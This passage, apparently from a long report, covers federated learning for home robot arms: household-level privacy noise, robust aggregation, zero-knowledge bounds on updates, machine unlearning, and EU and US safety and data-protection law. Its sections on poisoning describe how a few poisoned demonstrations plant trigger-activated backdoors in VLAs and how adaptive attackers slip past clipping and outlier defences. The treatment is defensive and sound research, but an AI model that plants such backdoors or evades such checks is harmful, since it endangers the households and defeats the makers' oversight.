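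These figures are the worst case that the general formula allows, and an attacker may not be able to learn this much. Noise that protects each trajectory probably gives the household some protection too. But a maker who advertised ε = 0.5 to households on this basis would mislead them.

The maker could instead use user-level differential privacy, which protects the whole household. The robot clips the home's entire update to a fixed maximum length and adds noise scaled to that limit, however many trajectories the home recorded. The guarantee then covers all the data the household contributed, including any that reveals the wheelchair.

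This takes a lot more noise, and a large fleet to absorb it. Suppose every arm takes part in 100 rounds, the robots use secure aggregation to share the noise, and the length of each update is at most 1. For the 300,000 trainable parameters in FedMVLA's action part, and with the same δ, the standard accounting gives roughly these totals:

| Arms in the fleet | ε for each household | Length of the accumulated noise | Longest possible accumulated update |
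|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 530 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 53 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 8 | 38 | 100 |

The last column assumes that every home's update points in the same direction in every round, which is far too optimistic, so the real ratios would be worse. With 1,000 arms and ε = 0.5, there would be too much noise for training to work. Training might work at ε = 8, but someone's odds could then shift by a factor of almost 3,000. Choosing a random subset of homes for each round would reduce the noise needed, and so would training fewer parameters. None of the robot studies here reports task success with household-level protection, so its effect on task success is unknown.

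Alternatively, the maker could limit how much each home contributes. If a household trains on only ten trajectories over the whole programme, the general bound at ε = 0.5 becomes 5, and δ rises to about 1%. This guarantee is still weak, since the odds could shift by a factor of about 150, but it is not meaningless. Each home would also discard 98% of its data. That might be acceptable for a fleet of a million arms, but with 20 wheelchair users it would leave 200 trajectories to learn from.

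### Parts that never leave the robot

Components that the robot never uploads, such as a private adapter, stored preferences or the personal model in Ditto, need no noise because the server receives nothing from them. Of the parts that Liu and colleagues tested, the action part loses the most to noise and probably reveals the most about the user, so it is the best candidate to keep local. This would avoid the 16-point loss, but the arm would also lose what it could learn from other homes about movement, including rare hazards, and nobody has compared the two losses.

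The part the robot uploads can still carry personal information. If the robot trains a shared vision module and a private action module on the same recordings, the recordings shape both. Bhujel and colleagues' attacker recovered every move from the vision layers alone, so keeping the action module private may not hide what the robot did.

A robot could separate the data as well as the model. The wheelchair user might record a session that she is happy to share, such as passing empty boxes across a table, and the arm would train the shared part of the model only on that session, with the private adapter switched off. Her daily routine would train only the adapter, so the updates would carry nothing from it and the arm would need no noise to hide it. But the fleet would learn nothing from her about handing someone a glass at lap height, the skill the next wheelchair user's arm would most need.

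## Can a maker catch unsafe updates that it is not allowed to see?

Suppose one of the 1,000 arms has a faulty force sensor and has learned to keep squeezing after the user has taken hold of the cup. If every arm sends its update separately, the maker can compare the faulty arm's update with the rest, test it in a simulator and leave it out. Secure aggregation is designed to prevent this kind of inspection by showing the server only the sum of the updates. The maker would see that the shared model had become slightly worse at handovers but could not tell which home was responsible. If the fault is in a private adapter, the maker receives nothing to inspect.

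The robot's safety filter would not catch every such fault either, since an arm can pick up the wrong medicine without breaking a limit.

### How little bad data it takes

Poisoning means deliberately corrupting a shared model through bad data or bad updates. A crude attack makes the model worse at everything, which the maker will notice when success rates fall. A backdoor is harder to notice because the model does what the attacker chose only when a particular cue appears, such as a word or an object. Otherwise it behaves normally, so it would pass any test that did not include the cue.

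Two studies from 2026 suggest that poisoning about 1% of the training data can be enough to plant a backdoor in a VLA. In *!Imperio, smolVLA*, Bühler and Schutera (2026) trained a real low-cost arm to place a toy brick, using 320 clean demonstrations and three poisoned ones. Without the cue that triggers the backdoor, the arm succeeded in about half its attempts, the same as an unpoisoned model. With the cue, it moved to one fixed posture and never succeeded. A single poisoned demonstration cut success with the cue to 6.7%, but the unpoisoned model also succeeded only 27.8% of the time when the unfamiliar cue was present, so poisoning explains only part of the drop. The study covers one task, one model and one type of robot.

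In *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested four VLAs, mostly in simulation, with 1% of the demonstrations poisoned. When the cue was present, the robots completed a different task chosen by the attacker in 78.2% of attempts on average. Success on ordinary tasks fell by only three or four percentage points. This attacker also controlled how the model trained, as a malicious client in federated learning would.

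Neither study used federated learning, where data from other homes dilutes the bad data. If each of the 1,000 arms has 500 trajectories, 1% of the fleet's data is 5,000 trajectories, or all the data from ten homes. However, the number of poisoned samples may matter more than their share of the data. Bühler and Schutera cite research in which about 250 poisoned samples were enough to compromise language models of very different sizes, and they leave open whether something similar holds for robots.

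### Limiting what one robot can change

A malicious client can send a different update from the one its training produced. Suppose 100 equally weighted clients share a model that has nearly finished training, so the honest updates are close to zero. An attacker who wants to move the model by one unit in some direction can multiply that change by 100 before sending it. The server divides by 100 when it averages the updates, so the shared model moves by about one unit.

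The server can prevent this by norm clipping, the same cap on an update's length that robots apply before adding privacy noise. If the cap is 1, the attacker can contribute at most 0.01 to the average, and ten attackers together can contribute at most 0.1.

Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues (2021), in *RoFL*, tested clipping, which limits the length of each client's update, on image classifiers with 30 or 40 clients in each round. Without a limit, one client planted a backdoor in a single round by scaling up its update. A suitable limit stopped this attack with almost no loss of accuracy. Honest updates get shorter as training goes on, so Lycklama and colleagues suggest resetting the limit each round to 1.5 times the median update length.

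Clipping worked less well when one malicious client took part in every round and its backdoor targeted rare images. The backdoor reached 50% success after 75 rounds on one task and after 500 on the other, because few honest clients had such images and their updates did little to counteract it. A backdoor targeting common images stayed below 10% success, since the honest clients' own images kept correcting it.

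Lycklama and colleagues consider this kind of persistence unlikely in practice, since a server that picks at random from hundreds of thousands of devices rarely picks the same one repeatedly. That is less reassuring for a fleet of 1,000 arms that all train in every round, because a compromised arm would always be present, although its weight would be a thousandth instead of a thirtieth. Some of the most dangerous cases are also rare, such as a child's hand between the gripper and the object.

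### Honest robots that look like attackers

The server can also compare the updates with each other and reduce the influence of any that stand out. One method, the trimmed mean, discards the highest and lowest values of each parameter before averaging. Suppose that, of ten homes, three send 1.9 for a parameter, three send 2.0, three send 2.1 and the tenth sends 3.0. The plain average is 2.1, while the trimmed mean, which leaves out the 3.0 and one 1.9, is 2.01. If the tenth home is malicious and sends 300, the plain average rises to 31.8 but the trimmed mean is still 2.01.

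The rule therefore treats 3.0 and 300 the same way, although 3.0 is a genuine value that the wheelchair user's robot arm learned. If all 20 wheelchair users' arms send values near 3.0, and the server trims the top and bottom 5% of 1,000 values, it removes all 20 in every round. The shared model never learns to deliver at lap height. The maker might not notice, because 2% of homes barely affect the fleet's average success rate.

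Robots can also look unusual for ordinary reasons, such as the camera's viewpoint, or the differences in calibration and operators that caused the mismatched wrist rotations Duan and colleagues recorded.

Krum, another common rule, scores each update by its distance from its nearest neighbours and keeps the one with the smallest distance. In *FedStrategist* (2025), with five malicious clients out of 20, Krum failed completely when the clients' data differed strongly, and no fixed rule was best in every setting. *FAROS* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that looks for hidden anomalies more aggressively when the updates are alike and more cautiously when they are spread out, so that it penalises fewer honest outliers. It still assumes that most of the clients in each round are honest.

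The test closest to a household robot is in *Navigation as Attackers Wish* (Zhang, Di and colleagues, 2022). They planted a backdoor in a federated navigation agent like Zhou and Wang's, with each simulated building as a client. In tests on the multilingual RxR benchmark, in buildings new to the agent, the attack made it head for a visual marker regardless of its instructions.

| How the server combines updates | Agent heads for the marker, after an attack | Routes completed, with no attack |
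|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 73% | 39.4% |
| Trimmed mean | 83% | 34.0% |
| Bulyan (selects similar updates, then trims) | 76% | 39.4% |
| FLTrust (compares updates with the server's own) | 96% | 21.3% |
| Zhang and colleagues' method | 49% | 39.0% |

An agent that nobody had attacked chose the marked direction 9% of the time. The three established defences all did worse than plain averaging, and two of them also made the agent worse at its job when there was no attack. Zhang and colleagues explain that buildings differ so much that the server cannot tell a malicious update from one that comes from an unusual house. When Bulyan wrongly discards honest clients, the remaining malicious ones have more weight.

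In the paper's method, each client also trains two short lists of numbers that capture how the agent connects words with what it sees, and the server compares those lists instead of the models. This was the best defence, but the agent still headed for the marker about half the time. The server also has to see each client's lists separately.

The maker could try comparing wheelchair users' arms only with each other, so that 3.0 would look normal. But it would need to know who uses a wheelchair, and a group of 20 is easier to take over than a fleet of 1,000. If 21 malicious arms claimed to belong, they would outnumber the honest ones. Lycklama and colleagues argue that clipping has a more basic problem, because a limit tight enough to stop every attack on rare cases would also stop the model from learning from honest people whose data are rare.

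### Proving that a hidden update is within bounds

Trimming and Krum need the server to compare individual updates. Doing the same calculations on encrypted updates is prohibitively expensive, according to Lycklama and colleagues. Checking each update against a fixed limit is much simpler, and their system, RoFL, does it without revealing the update:

1. The arm puts each number in its update into a commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. The server cannot read the number, and the arm cannot change it afterwards.
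2. The arm attaches a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the server that the sealed numbers respect the limit and reveals nothing else about them.
3. The server discards any update whose proof fails.
4. The server adds the remaining commitments while they are still sealed, and can open only the total.

Proofs for 262,000 parameters took 157 seconds on a powerful computer and 514 seconds on a weaker one. They raised each client's upload to 75 MB, 72 times the size of the update alone. The largest model tested had 818,000 parameters. FedMVLA's action part, with 300,000, is within that range, and its proofs would take roughly ten minutes per round on the weaker computer. Proofs for all 8.5 million of FedMVLA's trainable parameters would take about 4.6 hours on that computer and require a 2.4 GB upload, if time and upload size keep growing in proportion to the number of parameters.

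If the limit applies to each number separately, the server can check a random sample that it chooses after the arm has sealed everything. When at least 0.5% of the numbers break the limit, a sample of about 3,700 has only a 1 in 100 million chance of missing them all. Sampling cut the time on the powerful computer from 154 seconds to 9. Sampling does not work for a limit on the total length, because it could miss a single enormous number that corrupts the calculation.

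A cheating client can still disrupt RoFL by breaking the masking protocol, because the server detects the error but has to abandon the round. *Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo, 2025) removes the cheating client's effect and finishes the sum, with three exchanges of messages instead of RoFL's six. A malicious client can then influence the result only by misreporting its update within the permitted range. The privacy proof assumes that the server follows the protocol, and the tests allow for at most 5% corrupt clients. Ma and colleagues also dispute RoFL's claim to keep updates private from a server that cheats, because nobody has proved this for the version that includes the clients' proofs.

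A limit on each update achieves little if one robot can send 50 updates. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) suggests group signatures, which show that a message came from a registered robot without identifying which one. A controlled form of linking reveals when two messages in the same context came from the same robot.

A proof that an update is small cannot show that the robot arm will still stop for a toddler, and a patient attacker can stay within the size limit in every round.

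Alternatively, the maker can run secure aggregation within small groups and compare the groups' sums. With 50 groups of 20 arms, the server sees 50 sums and can take their median. If 2% of arms are malicious, about a third of the groups contain at least one, and the median can still work. If 5% are malicious, about 64% of groups are affected, and the median may fail. Groups of five would reduce the affected share to 23%, but a sum of five updates hides each home much less well. Dropping a suspicious group of 20 also discards updates from up to 19 honest homes.

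### Comparing against the maker's own data

FLTrust, which did very badly on navigation, relies on a small clean dataset held by the server. The server trains on it and gives more weight to client updates whose direction is closer to that of its own update. Hu, Hu and colleagues object that such a dataset conflicts with the purpose of federated learning and is hard to obtain. This is less of a problem for a robot maker, which can record demonstrations in its own test kitchens. But if nobody in those kitchens uses a wheelchair, the comparison is biased against wheelchair users.

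The maker can also use the clean data after aggregation, by briefly training the combined model on it to remove a backdoor. *Hammer and Anvil* (Fenaux, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains why neither approach is enough alone. Rules that detect or limit outliers stop updates that deviate a lot from the honest ones, and clean training removes the effects of small deviations, so an attacker can choose deviations between the two. In the paper's tests, an attacker who knew the server's rule and every honest update broke all 13 defences with at most four malicious clients out of 20, and in some cases with only one.

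Three combinations of outlier detection and clean training held up in every setting tested. The clean set had only 2,000 samples, which was 4% of the training data and less than the average client had. It remains a conjecture that the two kinds of defence can always be made to overlap.

With secure aggregation, the maker could no longer use outlier detection, which needs individual updates, but it could still use clean training, which needs only the combined model. It could replace outlier detection with RoFL's proofs that each update is within a length limit, though an adaptive attacker can evade that kind of defence. Clean training may also erase legitimate differences between users. In the fleet of three homes, the wheelchair user's data moved the shared parameter by only 0.07, a small change of the kind that clean training removes.

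### Defending the robot at home

Some defences work on the robot itself, so the maker doesn't need to see the updates. *Ditto*, for example, gives each client a personal model. Its experiments used standard machine-learning datasets and included clients with corrupted labels, random updates and scaled-up updates. Honest clients' personal models generally performed better than models from robust averaging.

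The stronger the penalty that ties the personal model to the shared one, the more of an attack gets through. Suppose an attacker pushes the wheelchair user's shared parameter from 2.07 to 10, while the best value for her own data is still 3.0. With $\lambda = 0.5$, her personal value becomes 5.33, and with $\lambda = 0.05$ it becomes 3.33. For a simple class of linear problems, *Ditto* shows that the best penalty gets weaker as the number of malicious clients grows. However, a weaker penalty also means that her arm learns less from honest homes.

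Her data can protect against an attack only if they are relevant to it. If nothing in her home resembles the cue for a backdoor, her loss does not depend on the parameter that the backdoor targets. The penalty then pulls that parameter all the way to the poisoned value, however small $\lambda$ is. The protection is therefore weakest in situations that never occur in her home, where she also depends most on the fleet.

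*TrustVLA* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) looks for backdoors as they activate. It measures how the VLA's internal uncertainty varies across the camera image and compares this with a few clean runs. If the pattern is abnormal, it covers small patches of the image until the pattern returns to normal, then paints over the responsible patch and lets the robot continue. If it finds no responsible patch, it switches to a fail-safe state.

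In simulation, TrustVLA cut the success rate of one family of visual backdoors from 100% to 7.0% on average and barely affected ordinary tasks. A check on the changes in the model's parameters left the success rate at 99.9%, which suggests that seeing the parameters would not always help a maker much. TrustVLA is designed for visual cues that occupy a small part of the image. Recovery is not guaranteed when the cue changes the whole image or is an ordinary part of the task, and an attacker who knows the defence may get round it. On a personalised arm, the clean runs would probably need repeating after each update, since adaptation changes what counts as normal.

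### Why noise makes attackers harder to find

Privacy noise also makes malicious updates harder to detect. Suppose each arm clips its update of 300,000 numbers to a length of 1, then adds noise with a standard deviation of 1 to every number. The noise alone has a length of about 548, so the server has to accept updates that long from everyone. A malicious arm can skip the noise and send an update of its choosing with length 548. Among 1,000 arms, this moves the average by 0.55, while all the honest changes together can move it by at most 1. Without the noise, clipping would limit the malicious arm's effect on the average to 0.001.

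*On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2023) proves that any method that tolerates a given share of malicious machines and gives the honest ones differential privacy must accept some minimum error. This minimum grows with the share of malicious machines and the strength of the privacy guarantee. The proof covers estimating an average and assumes that each machine's own messages must satisfy differential privacy. Robots that use secure aggregation to split the noise needed for privacy can add far less of it, but then the server can no longer compare their updates.

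### Reports that need no recordings

The maker could collect test results from each robot instead of its data. With every release, it could send a set of test scenes, including one with a child's hand near the gripper. Each robot would run its own combination of shared and local parts on these scenes with the motors off, then return a digitally signed count of the tests it passed. One call to the policy took 177 milliseconds on Agarwal's laptop, and at that speed 1,000 single-step tests would take about three minutes. This is the only check described here that also covers the local part.

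The signature shows which robot sent the result, but proving that the tested model is the one controlling the arm would require secure hardware that controls what the robot loads. A model with a backdoor would pass the tests unless the scenes happened to contain the backdoor's trigger. The results can also reveal private information, because an arm that fails the standard handover test but passes the one at lap height probably belongs to a wheelchair user. To reveal less, the arm could report only whether it passed every test that matters for its home, but the maker would then learn less about any failure.

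Tests cover only the situations the maker thought of, so it would also want to know what happens in real use. Each arm could count how often its safety filter stepped in, and a secure sum would give the total for the fleet. Suppose the filter intervenes twice a day in a typical home, or 2,000 times a day across the fleet. If each arm caps its daily count at 20, adding noise with a standard deviation of about 28 to the total gives each household an ε of 1 for that day's report. A rise from 2,000 to 2,300 after an update would be obvious. Among the 20 arms used by wheelchair users, a rise from 40 to 60 would be too small to distinguish from the noise. Daily reports would also use up the privacy budget quickly, so a weekly or monthly total might be wiser.

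The same proofs that bound a hidden update could bound a hidden count, so one dishonest arm could shift the total by at most 20. Splitting each count between two independent servers would make such checks more efficient. An arm with three interventions could send 812 to one server and −809 to the other. Only the sum of the two servers' totals would reveal the number of interventions across all arms. Lycklama and colleagues report, from conversations with companies, that organisations have struggled to set up independent servers, even when an outside non-profit runs one of them.

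A low count of interventions does not always mean that an arm is safe, because an arm whose camera fails to detect people will report none. The maker would also need the number of attempts made near people and a second count that does not depend on the camera, such as unexpected contacts measured by the force sensors.

No robot study described here has tried signed tests or private incident counts, and there is no agreed standard for them. The closest document is *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning Architecture for Multi-Tenant AI Agent Systems* (Kale, 2026), an Internet-Draft about software agents that serve several organisations. Internet-Drafts are working documents of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many internet standards. A Cisco employee submitted this one individually, with no IETF working group or consensus behind it, and the January version was due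 to expire on 7 July 2026.

The draft specifies clipping, noise and federated averaging, and recommends an ε between 1 and 10. It calls for audit logs of aggregation in systems that aim to comply with European data protection law. It assumes that the participating organisations are honest and states that the basic design does not protect against poisoned updates. For stronger security, it offers secure aggregation and the median as separate options, but does not mention that a server using secure aggregation learns only the sum of the updates and so cannot calculate their median.

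## What does the law ask of a robot that keeps learning in a home?

A robot arm that learns in someone's home falls under two bodies of law in the European Union. Data protection law governs what the arm records and what training produces from the recordings, and product safety law governs the arm itself. Continued learning across a fleet makes it harder to comply with both, because data protection law generally requires a company to delete a person's data on request, and product safety law generally requires the robot in the home to match the one its maker assessed.

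### When an update counts as personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. The arm's recordings plainly qualify, but it is less clear whether the numbers it sends to the maker do. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *Federated Learning* (2025) notes that personal data may be present on each device, in what the devices exchange, and in the trained models. The EDPS warns against assuming that updates or models are anonymous. It wants the controller, the party that decides why and how to use the data, to ask at the design stage whether anyone could extract information about an individual from the numbers exchanged. It expects that reconstructing the original data will often be impossible, but says the answer depends on the case.

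The maker of the 1,000 arms could not safely assume that the updates aren't personal data. Attackers have recovered a simulated robot's moves from its gradients, although nobody has tried this on a full round's update from a home arm. Without secure aggregation, the maker also knows which arm sent each update, so it could link any leaked information to a household it can name.

The main guidance on the finished model comes from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities. Under the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting personal data from the model itself and the likelihood of obtaining them by querying it are both insignificant for every person whose data went into training. A low average risk is not enough. If the shared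 model protects 980 homes well but leaks personal data about the 20 wheelchair users, it is not anonymous.

The Board also considers that some models, such as one fine-tuned to mimic someone's voice, can never be anonymous because their purpose is to reproduce information about a person in the training data. An adapter that makes a robot arm reproduce one woman's preferred reach and timing seems similar. That matters little while the adapter stays on her robot arm, but RoboFL's server stores a separate adapter for each client, so it would hold personal data if the clients were homes.

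A maker that claims its model is anonymous must show that it is. The Board lists differential privacy and tests against known attacks as relevant evidence, but notes that passing a test proves resistance only to the attacks tested. An authority that cannot confirm the claim from the maker's documents may conclude that the maker has breached the GDPR's accountability duty. The Board also distinguishes models that only employees can access from public ones. A shared model stored on 1,000 arms in private homes is closer to a public model, since anyone who buys an arm can try to copy it.

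The GDPR does not apply to an anonymous model, but it still applies to the recordings and to whatever the robot collects afterwards.

### People who never signed up

The EDPS points out that training on the robot needs a legal basis even if nothing leaves the home. The wheelchair user's recordings reveal a disability, so the GDPR treats them as health data, and the maker will usually need her explicit consent. For less sensitive data, the maker could instead rely on a legitimate interest, though the person can still object. Under the EDPB's test, the interest must be real and lawful, there must be no less intrusive way to pursue it, and the person's rights must not outweigh it. Federated learning helps meet the second requirement because collecting everyone's videos would be more intrusive.

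The carer, the nephew and the plumber are harder cases. The GDPR exempts purely personal or household activities, so the user probably doesn't need the plumber's consent to let her own robot see him. The exemption does not cover a company that provides the means of processing, and a maker that trains on the resulting data is pursuing its own purposes. *Privacy in the age of robotics*, from the International Association of Privacy Professionals, adopts the principle that people who share a space with a robot should be able to make informed decisions about their privacy. It also warns that people in anonymised video may still be identifiable. A notice on the front door would inform the plumber but do little for the nephew, who is four, and a carer whose job depends on entering the flat is not very free to refuse.

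The maker could exclude every attempt with a second person in view from training. The safety filter would still use the camera to detect people, but the arm would not store what it saw. If a carer is present for 10 of the user's 16 waking hours, this would discard about 60% of her attempts. It would also discard nearly every example of the arm working around a bystander, which is what the fleet most needs to learn. The maker would have to stage those situations with volunteers.

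The GDPR requires an impact assessment before processing that is likely to create a high risk, and cameras recording health data in 1,000 homes would almost certainly qualify. The UK government's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Data protection considerations for implementing federated learning* (2024) lists threats to assess. An attacker might observe the gradients, follow the model's changes over time, see a single client's update, or manipulate the model. Secure aggregation protects each client's update but makes manipulation harder to detect, so an assessment that treats privacy and manipulation separately would miss this conflict. The maker would also have to review the assessment when the risk changes, for example when the fleet starts sharing a new part of the model.

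### Erasing one household from a shared model

If the wheelchair user returns her robot arm and withdraws her consent, Article 17 of the GDPR requires the maker to erase her data, normally within a month, unless another legal ground or an exception applies. Wiping the arm erases her recordings and her private adapter, but the server may still hold her past updates. A trace of her data also remains in the shared model, which 999 other homes are using.

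Writing about medical research in *AI and federated learning*, the law firm Hogan Lovells lists as an advantage of federated learning that a patient's withdrawal affects only the local site. It also cautions that locally trained models may contain residual personal data. If they do, the average of those models may contain some too, and a withdrawal could affect more than the local site.

Federated unlearning means removing one client's influence from a shared model. After a single round, subtracting the client's contribution and rescaling the remaining weights is enough. In the fleet of three homes, the wheelchair user's value of 3.0 had a weight of 0.1 and the shared value was 2.07. Removing her contribution gives (2.07 − 0.3)/0.9, or about 1.97, exactly what the other two homes would have produced alone. This no longer works after a second round. If each home moves the parameter halfway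 from 2.07 towards its own earlier value, the average is 2.07 again, and removing her second-round contribution gives 2.02, compared with 1.97 if she had never taken part. About half of her influence remains, because the other homes started the second round from a model she had already changed.

Only retraining without her data removes her influence exactly. With the compact add-on for π0.5, each remaining arm would spend nearly seven hours uploading at 1 MB per second over 100 rounds. The other 999 homes would also need to have kept their old recordings, so honouring one household's deletion request would depend on no other household having deleted its own.

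Bourtoule and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, reduced the retraining needed after a deletion by splitting the data into groups and training a separate model on each, so a deletion affects only one. With 20 groups of 50 homes, the maker would retrain only the model for the affected group. But the method combines the models' predictions by something like a vote, which suits labels better than movements, and each model learns from fewer homes.

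*FedEraser* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2021) takes another approach, in which the server keeps past updates from every client. To erase one client, the server replays the earlier rounds without it, having the others train only briefly each time. This brief training sets the direction of each new update, and the stored update sets its length. The method was about four times as fast as retraining in experiments on standard datasets, not robots. For 1,000 arms and 100 rounds, however, the stored updates would take up 24 TB. The server would also hold each home's updates separately, which secure aggregation is meant to prevent, and the maker would have to keep this personal data for years.

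In *Federated Unlearning* (Halimi and colleagues, 2022), the departing client trains the model to perform worse on its own data, without moving it too far from an average of the other clients' models. The remaining clients then repair the model in a few ordinary rounds. This needs no stored updates, and it might also be compatible with secure aggregation, because the client can work out the others' average from the shared model and its own last contribution. The experiments used handwritten digits. On a robot arm, performing worse on the wheelchair user's data means learning to hand over a glass badly at lap height, and the next wheelchair user's arm would receive any of that damage the repair rounds didn't fix.

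| Method | What it needs | Main cost for 1,000 arms |
|---|---|---|
| Full retraining | All other homes' old recordings | About 7 hours of uploading per arm |
| Retraining one group | A separate model for each group | Each model learns from fewer homes |
| FedEraser | Every home's past updates | About 24 TB, and no secure aggregation |
| Reversed training by the departing home | Her recordings and her cooperation | The model may get worse at her tasks |

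It is also hard to check that unlearning has worked. *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations to Avoid a False Sense of Privacy* (Hayes and colleagues, 2024) found that the usual tests overestimate how well approximate methods protect the erased data. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested language models after unlearning designed to preserve their other abilities. The models retained on average 21% of what they should have forgotten, and 83% after compression to 4 bits per weight. Home robots often need compressed models to run at all, so the maker should test the version that the arms use.

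An unlearned model is also a new release, so it needs the same shadow testing and staged rollout as any other update, carried out in homes whose owners did not request the change.

### Can privacy noise replace erasure?

If training satisfied household-level differential privacy, the shared model would have come out nearly the same without the wheelchair user's data. The usual mathematical definition of approximate unlearning requires the unlearned model to be hard to distinguish from one retrained without her data, within a factor of $e^\varepsilon$ and a small allowance $\delta$. A maker with a strong household-level guarantee would therefore meet this definition without changing the model.

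The guarantee weakens with each household that leaves. At ε = 0.5, one household can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most 1.65. If 20 households leave, the group's limit rises to ε = 10, a factor of about 22,000. With 1,000 robot arms, even the ε = 0.5 guarantee that applies before anyone leaves would need too much noise for training to work. A guarantee for single trajectories, such as FedMVLA's, does not cover all of a household's data.

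Legally, differential-privacy noise helps by supporting the claim that the model is anonymous. An anonymous model is not subject to erasure requests, but the EDPB sets no value of ε at which a model counts as anonymous. A reasonable maker would use noise as part of its evidence of anonymity, keep the most personal parts of the model on the robot, and periodically retrain on current participants only, so that the influence of former participants eventually disappears.

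### EU safety law for machines that change themselves

The EU's Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 applies from 20 January 2027. It excludes some electrical household appliances that other EU laws cover, so a maker must first determine whether a robot arm that fetches cups is excluded. Personal care robots have generally counted as machinery until now.

The regulation requires an independent body, rather than the maker alone, to assess safety components with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour that use machine learning to perform a safety function. In the arm, the critical component is the model that locates people for the safety filter. If the maker trains this model once and freezes it, there is a good argument that it does not evolve. That argument no longer holds if the fleet keeps improving the model through federated learning. The maker therefore has a legal reason, as well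 as a technical one, to keep this model out of the shared training.

The rest of the arm can learn, but the control system of a self-evolving machine must not make it act beyond its defined task and movement space. It must also be possible to correct the machine at all times. A policy that adapts freely behind a fixed filter fits these rules fairly well.

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, would have added a second set of duties, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended it in July 2026. The French occupational safety body Eurogip explains in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* that the change moved machinery from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I so that machinery law would govern AI in machines. AI embedded in such products is now outside the direct scope of the high-risk rules, according to Mondaq's *The Digital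 Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026).

Medical devices remain in scope. According to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the high-risk rules will apply to AI in products such as medical devices, toys and lifts from 2 August 2028. EU law counts a product intended to compensate for a disability as a medical device. The couple's arm, sold as a household helper, would therefore come under machinery law, while the same arm marketed to the wheelchair user as a disability aid could also come under the AI Act. Arms already on sale before that date would be covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, which regulators are to judge for each type and model. It is unclear how much fleet learning would count as a significant design change.

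### What a maker can declare in advance

Article 43(4) of the AI Act requires a new assessment when a provider substantially modifies a high-risk system. For systems that continue to learn after sale, changes do not count as a substantial modification if the provider set them in advance at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. Similarly, under the Machinery Regulation, a modification is substantial only if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it and it creates a new hazard or increases a risk so much that the machine needs further protection.

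Under both laws, a maker therefore benefits from writing down early how the arm may change. The table applies the laws' wording to the running example, but an assessor might be stricter.

| Change after sale | What the maker could declare | New assessment? |
|---|---|---|
| User asks for more distance | Any distance from 0.5 m up to a fixed cap | No |
| Arm learns a lower delivery height | 55 to 110 cm, within the force limit | No |
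| Arm stops asking "Have you got it?" | Only for cold, unbreakable objects, with nobody else in reach | No, if the arm can check these conditions |
| Arm trains a private adapter | Training method, size limit, tests to pass before use | Probably not |
| Fleet releases a new shared model | Training method, tests, staged release | Probably not |
| Fleet retrains the filter's people detector | Little that would satisfy an assessor | Probably yes |
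| User wants less than 0.5 m around her head | Nothing, because the floor is part of the safety case | Yes |
| Arm begins handing out medicine | Nothing, if the original purpose was fetching household objects | Yes |

The first three rows are easy to assess because a tester can try the extremes. Five settings, each with a minimum and a maximum, give 32 combinations, which a laboratory might test in a week. An adapter with hundreds of thousands of weights has no such list. The maker can declare the procedure that produces the adapter, the limits enforced outside it and the tests it must pass, but not what it will have learned. Whether an assessor accepts this will probably depend on how much the filter can guarantee on its own. The filters tested on VLAs so far have not prevented every collision.

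The maker has to describe the changes precisely enough for someone to test them, which means deciding before sale what a wheelchair user might need. A declaration as broad as "the arm may adapt to its user" would set no limit, because it covers every change.

### Safety standards

According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026), until harmonised standards exist for the new rules, makers must still assess risks against existing technical standards and, to avoid liability, take account of the state of science and technology. The closest standard for a robot arm in the home is ISO 13482. Its 2014 edition covers personal care robots, and the International Organization for Standardization has been revising it to cover service robots more broadly. ISO 10218, for industrial robots, has a 2025 edition that includes earlier guidance on robots working beside people.

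That guidance, ISO/TS 15066 from 2016, gives force limits for each part of the body. A robot may press against a hand with up to 140 newtons and a face with up to 65. The half-metre forearm in the earlier example exerted 20 newtons, well within both limits. But the limits are for adult workers, so a maker should not apply them to a toddler's face.

Safety engineers also rate control systems by how rarely they fail dangerously. ISO 13849-1, last revised in 2023, defines performance level d, which is common for robots working near people, as less than one dangerous failure per million hours. Suppose the arm's people detector misses someone once in 1,000 approaches and the arm makes 20 approaches a day. The detector then fails about once every 50 days, or 1,200 hours, which is about 800 times the limit for level d. The comparison is rough because the standard deals mainly with faults in the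 control system, not with errors in interpreting images from a working camera. It still shows how far a learned detector is from the reliability that engineers expect of an emergency stop. ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in 2024, discusses how to use AI in safety functions, but it is a technical report and sets no binding requirements.

### The United States and China

The United States has no general pre-sale assessment for home robots, so much of the legal pressure comes from lawsuits after an accident. In a July 2026 Mondaq article, a product liability lawyer explains why the usual claims are hard to apply to robots that keep learning. A plaintiff alleging a design defect must show that the product was unreasonably dangerous as designed, but a robot that learns after purchase no longer has a single design. Claims of inadequate warning may be easier to make. The lawyer asks whether buyers know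 how often a robot confuses a child with an adult, or that a remote operator may see into their homes. The lawyer adds that homeowners', product and cyber insurance may each exclude part of the damage when one accident injures a visitor and exposes recordings of them.

The US has a close counterpart to Article 43(4) for medical devices. The Food and Drug Administration lets a maker submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes to AI software, how the maker will test them and what risks they carry. Its final guidance of December 2024 allows changes that differ between devices by site or patient, so it could in principle cover a robotic arm that adapts to each user.

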